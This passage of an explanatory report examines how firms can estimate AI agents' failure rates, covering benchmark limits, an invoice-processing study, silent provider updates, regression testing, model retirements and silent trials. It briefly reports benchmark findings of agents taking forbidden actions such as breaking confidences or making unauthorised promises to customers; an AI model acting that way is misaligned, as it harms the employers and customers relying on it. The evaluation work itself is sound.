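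Barres and colleagues' results show that agents may also miss organisational requirements more often than technical ones. They placed agents in 100 simulated jobs with easy technical work but difficult questions about approval, promises and confidential information. On average, the agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, passed every check in 68.2% of runs. General capability, as measured by a broad index, correlated strongly with performance on most checks (0.87) but only weakly with whether models kept a confidence (0.30). A firm would therefore learn little from a model's general scores about whether it would keep information confidential.

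The agent would probably score higher than 68.2% on ordinary days, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. When 54 professionals did the same workdays, the average agent outperformed them on everything except discretion, where it did about as well. So an agent that often falls short of a perfect day may still be no worse than the person who would otherwise do the job.

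Even a simulated company can have less irrelevant material to search through than a real one. *WorkWorlds* (2026) reconstructs a pharmaceutical company from a real firm's historical data. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria in environments experts built for each task, but 68.0% when they had all the materials an employee could see. Swapping one expert's environment for another's changed the result by 6.6 points on average. For the accounts department, a test that supplied each invoice with its order and receipt would leave out the work of finding those documents among thousands of others.

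### Supplier invoices and mismatched components

One published test resembles the accounts department's problem. Rui Yang Teo's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026), an article published by the World Economic Forum, describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a company that processes over $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. MIT's *Rui Yang Teo* probably describes the same research, as a master's project on accounts payable at a large health care company. The researchers built a system of agents that resolves invoice errors or passes them to a person, and ran four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices.

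The most capable and expensive combination did worst, resolving 91% of the 44 invoices without human help, compared with 95% for a budget combination and 100% for a mid-priced one. Every failure occurred in identifying duplicate invoices, where the system had to weigh five competing rules. Teo attributes the result to the stronger model hedging on borderline matches that a simpler model just flagged.

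The best and worst combinations differ by four invoices. If they were equally reliable and disagreed on four invoices, one of them would get all four right by chance one time in eight. The test therefore does not establish that stronger models are worse at this work. But the results give no reason to pay for the premium combination, which shows that a stronger model's reputation cannot replace a trial.

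To save money, the researchers kept the premium reasoning model but paired it with a cheaper model to read the documents. The system then used about 68% more computation per invoice because the reasoning model had to clean up messier text before it could start. Separate benchmark scores for the two models could not have predicted this increase. The reading model's score would count its mistakes but not the extra work they caused for the reasoning model, and a benchmark for the reasoning model would normally supply clean text.

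More checking did not help either. A design in which a supervising agent reviewed each step and could send work back resolved exactly the same invoices as a fixed sequence of agents, but was slower. Teo notes that the test invoices had clearly defined errors, and that a second attempt might be more valuable on ambiguous ones. The company does have ambiguous invoices. One of its regional divisions processes 97% of its invoices without human intervention and another only 67%, because of complications such as suppliers with several bank accounts, inconsistent tax treatment and credit notes.

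### Why the size of an error matters

The ranking of Teo's combinations also depends on what their failures cost. Under the earlier assumptions, passing four possible duplicates to a clerk would cost €24, far less than paying one duplicate. But if systems were scored by the share of invoices they resolved without help, the one that passed these invoices to a clerk would rank below one that resolved more invoices but occasionally paid a duplicate.

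In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), Perrett, Elliott and colleagues measured the size of errors. They asked GPT-5.2 Codex 20 times to write a program for a 2016 statistics competition in which teams estimated the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. Three programs did not run. Eight were about as accurate as the middle-ranked entries in the original competition. Two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, in a field where an effect of 0.8 standard deviations counts as large.

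An average over the programs that ran would be meaningless here, because those two would determine it entirely. An error does the most damage when it is large enough to matter but ordinary enough to get past a reviewer. Anyone would notice a program that crashes, and almost anyone would notice an effect of a billion standard deviations. Another of the programs had a typical error of 3.07, and its results would be more likely to end up in a report.

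Rare errors can account for most of the cost of a system's failures. Suppose one invoice system makes 100 needless referrals a month, costing €600. A second makes only ten, costing €60, but once in every 10,000 invoices it pays a fraudulent bill for €50,000. On 2,000 invoices a month, that adds an expected monthly loss of €10,000. The second system's failures therefore cost nearly 17 times as much, although there are only about a tenth as many. A benchmark of 200 similar invoices would have only a 2% chance of including such a payment, so the second system would almost certainly score better. A payment cap like the one described earlier would limit this loss more reliably than a model with a higher score.

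Better models may not reduce all serious errors equally. When Barres and colleagues let the models reason for longer, failures to take required actions fell by 30%, but forbidden actions fell by only 10%. Someone can usually fix an omission later, but a promise to a customer or a leaked salary is hard to take back.

### How quickly the levels change

Completion rates go out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported a rate of 2.5% for the best agent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

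Completion rates can rise this fast because a small gain on each requirement greatly increases the chance of meeting all of them. If each project had 20 independent requirements, the increase from 2.5% to 41.3% would correspond to meeting each one 96% of the time instead of 83%. A firm that ruled out an agent in 2025 because it almost never finished a job may therefore have no good reason to rule out its successor. But the best agent still fell short on nearly six in ten projects, so a client could not rely on it without checking its work.

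The newest model METR tested dates from September 2025, so maintainers would probably accept current agents' work more often than METR found. It is less certain whether the gap between automated test scores and maintainers' acceptance has narrowed. In METR's data, the automated scores rose by 9.6 points a year more than adjusted acceptance, which would mean the gap was widening. But the difference was much smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

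## How updates change behaviour after the model has been tested

A new model version can do far more of a job than the previous one, but it also replaces the system that the organisation tested. Suppose a firm's accounts department tests a system in March, finds the failure rate acceptable and starts using it. By June, the provider may have changed the model or the software around it, and the firm may have changed its own forms and rules. The failure rate measured in March may then not apply to the system in use.

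### What can change under a tested system

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the provider's changes into three layers:

- **The model.** The provider may train it further, or store its weights with fewer digits so that it runs more cheaply.
- **The system around the model.** This includes the provider's own instructions, safety filters, search, tools, the routing of requests between models and the amount of reasoning allowed.
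- **The product in which people meet it.** A chatbot may behave differently from the API, the interface through which other programs use the model, even if both carry the same model name.

The same name may also come to refer to a different model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. Other developers also offer such names, called aliases, alongside names for fixed versions. Eight of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish release notes, but these cover launches and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour. None of the nine lets outsiders verify that the model answering their requests is the one in the published safety tests.

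Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 services from ten providers for over four months to see how often services change without notice (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*). Every hour, they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between runs, so the researchers compared averages over many requests and looked for sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, about 0.9 per service per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download but which in this study ran on providers' servers.

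The method detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 services. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the services were observed for a combined 6.9 years and the true rate could still be about 0.4 changes per service per year. The method works only where a provider returns probabilities, and it cannot show whether a change made the answers better or worse.

Concern about changing models goes back to a 2023 study of ChatGPT. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), the study found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% in three months, without any change of version. But Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared two explicitly different versions, so it was not evidence of a silent change.

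The organisation can also change the system's results, even if the provider changes nothing. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of measurement failures, lists drift in a system's inputs separately from silent updates by the provider. If the accounts department persuades most of its workshops to send typed invoices instead of photographs, model A's error rate will fall. If the firm raises its price tolerance from 2% to 3% and nobody edits the prompt, the system will keep referring invoices that the firm now wants to pay, so more of its answers will be failures even though the answers themselves have not changed.

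### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which uses Claude models to write and edit programs. In March and April 2026, some users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

| Change | In effect | Effect on users | Why testing did not prevent it |
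|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Tests showed a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted in return for speed |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Claude Code became forgetful and repetitive | The fault appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | The quality of the code fell | The first set of tests was too narrow to show the loss |

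Reasoning effort controls how long a model works on a problem before answering. At the high setting, Claude Code sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to medium. It told users about the change and later made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default. Anthropic restored the higher default after users said they would rather have better answers and choose the faster setting for simple tasks.

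The second change was meant to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can take account of why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete it again on every later turn of that session. A test that starts a new session for each task would never have triggered the bug. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed it. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, and the engineers needed over a week to find the cause.

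The third change was an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because its new model, Opus 4.7, wrote at length. Several weeks of tests showed no loss in performance. After the complaints, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

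A loss of this size is easy to miss. If an agent's success rate fell from 80% to 77%, testers would need to run about 2,900 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If they ran both versions on the same tasks, and one task in ten passed on one version but failed on the other, they would need about 870 tasks.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints suggested a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing them from the normal variation in feedback. This is the company's own account, and it includes no estimate of how many tasks failed as a result. The API was unaffected, so someone who reran a benchmark on Opus 4.6 through it would have found nothing wrong while Claude Code's users were getting worse results.

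### How a better average can hide losses

An update can raise a score and still break cases that used to work. Suppose the accounts department tests an old and a new version on the same 1,000 invoices, and the number of correct decisions rises from 900 to 920:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| **Old version wrong** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
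| **Total** | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The 30 invoices that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong are regressed cases. The change in the score is only the difference between gains and losses:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{\text{gained} - \text{lost}}{N} = \frac{50 - 30}{1{,}000} = 2\%$$

The same rise could come from 20 gains and no losses or from 100 gains and 80 losses, and nobody can tell which from the two scores.

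Whether the update is worth having depends on which kinds of error it fixes and which it introduces. If the 50 errors it fixes are needless referrals at €6 each and the 30 it introduces are wrong approvals at €800 each, the update saves €300 and costs €24,000. If it fixes 50 wrong approvals and introduces 30 needless referrals, it saves €40,000 and costs €180.

Staff also tend not to check the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. After some months with the old version, the clerks may have learned to check most of the invoices it gets wrong. Until they adjust to the update, they will keep checking invoices that the new version handles well and trust it on some that it now gets wrong.

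### Fifty runs per question

Comparing one run of each version exaggerates some changes and misses others, because a model can fail on different cases from run to run even without an update.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each on 900 questions from three benchmarks to separate real changes from chance. They changed only the model's name in the request. They counted a newer version as reliably better or worse on a question if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test showed that the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

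To check the method, they pooled the results of two versions on each question, assigned them to the versions at random and repeated the whole analysis 1,000 times. In at least 95% of these repeats, not one question counted as changed. With the real labels, every comparison contained both improvements and losses:

| Update | Benchmark | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
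|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge (SuperGPQA) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics (Omni-MATH hard) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions (IFBench) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

After the update to GPT-5.5, the model did reliably better on 34 of the 300 IFBench prompts and reliably worse on 25, while its average score rose by less than two points. Xu and Wu also compared GPT-5.4 directly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Wherever the average score improved, the newer model did reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions.

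These percentages would probably be lower for easy work. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, and rejected others, such as MMLU-Pro, where most results were consistent. A department whose system gets nearly every invoice right has less room for change in either direction.

A single run of each version would have been a poor substitute for the 50 runs. Across all nine comparisons, Xu and Wu found 202 cases that became reliably worse, but only 87 of these changed from right to wrong in one randomly chosen run of each version. Another 88 cases changed from right to wrong in those single runs, but the 50 runs did not confirm a reliable loss in any of them, and eight had reliably improved.

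Part of the decline with GPT-5.6 Sol came from formatting. IFBench has a strict grader and a loose one that tolerates small differences in layout. The score fell by 3.9 points under the strict grader but by only 0.04 under the loose one. A clerk reading the model's answers might notice no decline, but a program that expects the invoice total in a fixed place could reject more of them.

The same update can improve a model's performance with one prompt and worsen it with another. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares successive models' grades for how well a passage answers a search query with grades given by people. When GPT-5 Mini replaced GPT-4o Mini, agreement with people on one set of queries fell from 55.8% to 35.6% with a short prompt, but rose from 39.0% to 45.1% with a prompt that broke the judgement into fixed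 questions.

With the short prompt, 28.0% of the judgements regressed. This must be a share of all judgements, which makes it nearly half of those the older model got right. Yu and colleagues describe it as a share of the older model's correct judgements, but losing 28% of the roughly 60% it got right would have lowered agreement by at most about 17 points, and agreement fell by over 20. A minor update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash caused a regression in only 2.3%. Small updates can therefore be much safer than a change of generation, although each model made most of these judgements only once, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

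### Whether regressed cases can be predicted

If the department could tell which invoices the model was likely to start getting wrong after an update, it could send those to a clerk or back to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether such errors could be predicted in small open-weight models, mainly with five updates within the same model family. They compared signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer and the difference between the probabilities the two versions assigned to the same text. The benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

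No signal worked best for every task or every update. On multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, the new model's confidence was usually the most useful signal. Comparisons between the two versions helped more often with harder mathematics and with code. Combining several comparisons rarely did better than the best single one.

The regressed cases were not always ones that were difficult for the old model. The old model's low confidence predicted regressions fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.64, which is close to guessing.

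Errors introduced by an update are also harder to predict in live use, where an organisation does not know which cases the old version would have got right. Among the MMLU-Pro questions that the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85. Across all questions, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because the new model also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong.

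Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This gave a clear gain in one of three examples, where accuracy rose by 1.8 points, or about three of HumanEval's 164 problems. In the other two, the old model corrected some regressed cases but failed others that the new model would have got right. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so an organisation setting up the same system in advance might do worse. Many of the signals need access to a model's internals, which providers of closed models do not give. The method also works only while the old model is available.

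### When the old model stops answering

Providers eventually switch off old models. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it switched the model off on 30 November. Claude Opus 4.5 will follow on 22 January 2027.

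Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how software developers respond to such deadlines. Kim searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for changes that replaced a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and compared their dates with the shutdown dates. Two people checked a sample of 300 changes, and Kim used their judgements to correct the estimates. About 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown, and only 27% of those late replacements came within a month of it.

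Kim's summary goes too far in treating every late change as coming after the program had started to fail. The two checkers classed only 40% of the late changes as repairs to a working service. Another 45% looked like planned changes, with no mention of breakage, and 14% were tidying of model lists. On these figures, about a third of all replacements were late repairs. The data come from public code, including projects that may have had no users, so a firm with paid maintenance staff might do better. However, a project's popularity made no difference to whether it was late, and projects that had been through one model retirement were just as likely to be late for the next.

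Longer notice probably helps. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, only about 14% of the changes came late. For most of the models Anthropic retired with 60 to 76 days' notice, between 79% and 97% came late. But six months' notice was often not enough, and 97% of the changes away from one OpenAI preview model came late despite 183 days' notice. Developers may also have planned earlier for the Assistants API closure because they had to rewrite code, whereas changing a model may require only a new name.

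Most programs stop visibly when a model disappears, but some hide the error and keep producing answers. The checkers found this in 8% of the genuine replacements. One program for identifying dog breeds always answered "Golden Retriever". In an accounts department, software that treated a missing reply as "no discrepancy found" would approve every invoice.

Few developers seem to have tested the replacement model thoroughly. Only 4.5% of the messages accompanying the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, although some developers may have tested without saying so.

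### Fixed versions, regression tests and gradual release

The simplest protection is to request a fixed version of the model instead of an alias, which the provider can switch to a new model without warning. The filters and serving software around a fixed version may still change. Replicate, a company that hosts models, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so a customer can check that it is still using the version it tested. Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at the other providers and hosts they examined.

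This protection ends when the provider retires the dated version. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asks whether switching from a dated version of GPT-5 Mini to its short name would avoid the dated version's shutdown on 11 December 2026. The reply explains that the short name only points to the dated model. A firm can avoid retirement by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own servers, but it then has to maintain those servers and give up any closed model that might do the job better.

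Sixty days is also a short time to change a working system. If the accounts department needs six weeks to test and approve a replacement, it has less than three weeks left to fix any problems it finds. It could gain time by testing each new version when it is released instead of waiting for a retirement notice.

Old settings may also stop working after an update. From the API version of 21 October 2026, Anthropic rejects requests that set the temperature, so a department that relied on a temperature of zero would have to remove the setting and measure again how much the model's outputs vary.

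Regression tests rerun known cases after each change, as developers do with written rules. For a language model, testers have to run each case several times and record which results changed as well as the average. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends two sets of cases, one that stays the same and a fresh one that reflects how the inputs have changed. It also defines a simple measure of the difference between versions *t* and *t* + 1:

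$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Here *g<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) is the action that version *t* takes on case *x*, such as approving an invoice or referring it. In the example with 1,000 invoices, 80 decisions changed, so *D* is 8% although accuracy rose by only 2 points. A clerk should look at those 80 invoices first. *D* does not count changes that leave the action the same, such as a different cost centre on an approved invoice.

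A new model version may also need a new prompt. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for businesses, rates changing both at once as the riskiest kind of change and advises testing each separately before testing them together. The department could run the new model with the old prompt, then the old model with the new prompt, and finally the new model with the new prompt. The strategy also recommends running regression tests continuously, because a provider may make changes without announcing them.

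Chishti and colleagues propose setting a separate standard for each kind of risk and blocking any update that fails any of them. The accounts department might accept a few more needless referrals but no wrong approvals among 200 invoices with known faults. Even if the model approved none of the 200, its true rate of wrong approvals on faulty invoices could still be as high as about 1.5%. Chishti and colleagues tried their method by hand on only 25 prompts, which shows that it can reveal regressions but not how many it would miss.

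Gradual release limits the damage from errors that the tests miss. Suppose an update would cause ten extra wrong approvals a month, at a total cost of €8,000. If the department gives the new version only 5% of its invoices in the first month, the expected loss that month is €400. But with so few invoices, the department may not notice the problem. If the new version introduces errors in 1.5% of invoices, there is a 22% chance that none of the first 100 will be affected. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic promised gradual releases, broader tests and a waiting period for changes that might make the models less capable.

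### Change plans for medical devices

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lets a manufacturer include a plan for future changes when it applies to sell a medical device that uses AI. The plan sets out the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they may have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), published by the law firm Ballard Spahr, notes that some modifications still require a new application.

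A manufacturer might, for example, plan to retrain its tumour-detection software on scans from new hospitals, and commit to releasing the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one on a fixed set of images. The manufacturer would then have to choose the test and the pass mark before knowing the result, so a poor result would be harder to explain away.

An accounts department could write a similar plan for its own changes to prompts, tolerances and model versions. The plan would state which changes need a full retest, which results would block a change, and who can restore the old version. The FDA's approach works because the manufacturer controls the device's updates. A firm that rents a model lacks that control, so it would also need a contract requiring the provider to announce changes early enough for the firm to test them.

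## Estimating failure rates inside the workflow

The accounts department can measure the model's failure rate with a local evaluation, a test on cases from the department's own workflow, graded by its own standard. This takes a few hundred real invoices, some of the clerks' time and a written definition of failure.

NIST published a draft procedure for designing such tests, the TEVV-Athlon framework (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. Under the draft, an organisation states its objectives, builds tests that bear on them, runs the tests and asks what the results justify. There is no standard list of tests that every system must pass. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) gives the names of the four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct",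 "apply and measure" and "synthesize and interrogate". NIST calls the tests Events and Tools, and they produce data on "Blocks", which relate to whatever the organisation wants to measure. For the department, one Event could be a run on old invoices, and one Block could be wrong approvals.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The department should write down its types of failure and their costs before it sees any of the system's answers, because people can easily excuse an odd decision afterwards. It can use the earlier figures of €6 for a needless referral and €800 for a wrong approval.

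A department needs a separate rule for classifying some referrals, such as when the system sends a clerk an invoice with no order number and the clerk finds nothing wrong with it. Pan and colleagues would not call this referral needless, since they count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it lacks information and passes the case to a person. A department that counted all such referrals as failures would get a higher failure rate from the same decisions.

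### A test on 600 past invoices

The department draws 200 invoices of each kind at random from the last three months, so that it has enough cases of every kind. It can then weight the results to match the firm's actual mix of invoices.

The system has to receive each invoice's file as it stood on the day the invoice arrived, because the finished file may contain a goods receipt that came a week later or a clerk's note explaining the discrepancy. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) reports that ten language models averaged 91.0% on clinical cases when they had the completed file, but 74.2% when they had to work prospectively.

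Two clerks then decide the right outcome for each invoice without seeing the system's answer, and a senior colleague settles any disagreement. If a program does part of the grading, the department should check that it rejects deliberately wrong answers. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this with the programs that graded its 15 tasks. It also cites a re-examination of another benchmark, ELT-Bench, which found that most of the failed data-transformation tasks contained errors in the benchmark itself. A clerk should therefore read every recorded failure before the department counts it.

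The results might look like this:

| Kind of invoice | Share at the firm | Tested | Needless referrals | Wrong approvals | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed, single delivery | 20% | 200 | 2 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Several deliveries | 30% | 200 | 7 | 3 | 5.0% |
| Photographed | 50% | 200 | 20 | 4 | 12.0% |

Dividing the 36 failures by 600 gives 6.0%, which is too low because photographs make up a third of the test but half of the firm's invoices. Weighted by the firm's task mix, the failure rate is 7.7%. With *w<sub>d</sub>* for each kind's share at the firm, *e<sub>d</sub>* for its failure rate and *n<sub>d</sub>* for the number tested, the margin of error is

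$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_d w_d^2\,\frac{e_d(1-e_d)}{n_d}}$$

which is 2.4 percentage points here. The department should expect about 154 failures a month, and anything from 106 to 202 would be consistent with the test.

The cost is much less certain. Needless referrals would cost about €750 a month. Wrong approvals have a weighted rate of 1.45%, or 29 a month, and would cost €23,200 a month. But that estimate depends on only seven invoices, and with its margin of error it ranges from roughly €6,000 to €41,000.

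Running each invoice five times shows which decisions are unstable, but it adds less information about the failure rate than five times as many invoices would. If *n* is the number of invoices, *k* the number of runs of each, and *ρ* the correlation between two runs on the same invoice, the test is worth

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.8, the 3,000 runs are worth about 714. The best system that García-Carrasco and colleagues tested passed 98.7% of its runs, which is 74 out of 75. Those runs covered only 15 tasks, so they are weak evidence about how it would do on a sixteenth.

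### The rule of three

The system approved no faulty invoice among the 200 typed ones, but its true rate of wrong approvals on typed invoices may not be zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a clean result satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

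Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the typed invoices, the upper bound is 3/200, or 1.5%. The firm receives 400 of them a month, so it could still be paying up to six faulty ones, at a cost of €4,800.

If the department checks 300 cases and finds no failures, it can put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no failures. If the department finds one failure, it needs about 475 cases in total to keep the bound at 1%, and if it finds two, it needs about 630.

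The bound holds only for a random sample of independent cases and an unchanged system. Three hundred invoices from one supplier with one template may provide little more evidence than a single invoice. Picking the best of several attempts also weakens the bound. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of a clean run on 300 cases, but if ten such systems are tested, the chance that at least one has a clean run is 40%. The same applies when a developer tries ten prompts and reports the best.

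### Why hard cases do not give a rate

Testers often make test sets difficult on purpose. The department might collect 50 awkward invoices, such as duplicates with a changed invoice number or bills with new bank details, and find that the system mishandles 20, a failure rate of 40% that applies only to that collection. If such invoices make up one in ten that the firm receives, they add 4 percentage points to its overall failure rate. If they make up one in 1,000, they add 0.04 percentage points.

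Difficult cases are still worth testing because a random sample can easily miss them. If one invoice in 1,000 is difficult, a random sample of 600 has a 55% chance of containing none.

Chosen cases can yield an overall failure rate if they are a random sample from a group whose share of all cases the department knows. Suppose 5% of the firm's invoices are faulty. The department takes 200 faulty invoices at random from its records, and the system approves 58 of them, or 29%. The overall rate of wrong approvals is then 5% × 29% = 1.45%, as before, but the margin of error falls from 1.1 percentage points to 0.3. But the records contain only the faults that somebody noticed, and if those are the easier ones to spot, the estimate will be too low.

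### Three kinds of test in NIST's ARIA programme

NIST points out that red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, cannot directly show whether a failure occurs in normal use. A set of difficult invoices has the same limit. NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) therefore combines red-teaming with model testing, which uses fixed prompts, and field testing, in which people use the system in realistic settings. ARIA is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

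Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot with seven applications from five organisations. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals or plan trips. For the meal planner, the model test was a set of eight prompts, one of which asked for hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with coeliac disease. Red-teamers tried to get recipes with prohibited ingredients. Field testers planned a meal around their own diets. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

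| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The meal planner looked riskier with fixed prompts than in the field test, while the other two applications looked safer. Part of the difference arises because the fixed-prompt scores couldn't include questionnaires, which need human testers. But the gap remains on one question that graders answered for all three kinds of test, which was whether the meal planner had broken its rules about what to tell users. It scored 5.33 in model testing (the fixed prompts), 4.24 in red-teaming and 2.50 in field testing. NIST hasn't yet included measurement uncertainty in these scores, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They are also risk scores rather than failure rates, and the field testers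 were doing assigned tasks, so a company would still have to test the application on its own work.

### Silent trials

In a month-long silent trial, the system would decide on every invoice as it arrived, while the clerks worked as usual without seeing its decisions. Nobody would have to reconstruct old files, and the system would use the real order database, with its late receipts and duplicate suppliers. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized firms, calls silent trials the most important discipline in introducing an agent. It lists missing data, fragile connections between programs and employees' unrecorded corrections among the problems such trials reveal.

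A model's predictions are easy to grade when the correct answer becomes known anyway. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which a model predicted how long each child would stay across 1,052 admissions. The researchers hid the predictions from clinicians and compared them with the actual lengths of stay.

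The accounts department would have to compare the system's decisions with those of its clerks, who also make mistakes. Of 100 faulty invoices a month, the system would approve 29. If the clerks catch 80% of faulty invoices, and their mistakes are independent of the system's, about 23 of the system's 29 errors will show up as disagreements. In the other six cases, the clerk and the system both approve the invoice, so the error looks like a correct decision. The department therefore needs to recheck some of the decisions on which the clerks and the system agree.

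*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a silent trial of a program that checks a language-model agent's output for signs of fabrication. On the first live run, a rule against repeated text raised a false alarm over a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared, and the alarm would have recurred every day. An earlier offline test had missed the problem because it contained only four harmless cases. The developers corrected the rule the same day, and the program raised no alerts over the next 26 days (30 June to 25 July 2026).

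By the rule of three, the program could still raise a false alert on up to about 11% of days. The clean period also provides no evidence that it would catch a real fabrication, because it flagged nothing.

Silent trials are best established in medicine, but even there a review found huge variation in methods and measures and no clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). A vendor's statement that its product has passed a silent trial therefore means little unless the vendor also gives the number of cases, how they were graded and the failures found.

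### Releasing the system in stages

A silent trial cannot show how clerks will react to the system, so the next step is to let them see its proposals. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes three stages. The software first records how staff handle cases, then proposes each action for a person to accept or correct. Finally, it handles selected cases alone, though a person can still approve closing each one until the system is reliable enough.

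The main measure in the second stage is the acceptance rate, the share of proposals that staff accept. It is easy to collect and works for tasks with several right answers, some of which a fixed answer key would mark wrong. But acceptance is only a proxy for correctness. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns that close agreement between users and a model may reflect overreliance. If clerks accept 97% of proposals, the system may be excellent or the clerks may have stopped checking. Adding some invoices with known faults to the queue would help distinguish between these explanations.

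*Trace2Policy* (2026) reports a staged deployment in the auditing of logistics waybills (shipping documents), which is quite similar to invoice checking. Before deployment, a language model alone was right on 72.7% of 1,000 test waybills. The developers then deployed a system with about nine layers of rules, which a person had written over 22 days. Allowing for sampling error, its accuracy was between 77% and 82% on the same test set, between 75% and 79% on 2,000 newer waybills, and between 74% and 80% on waybills from a recent week.

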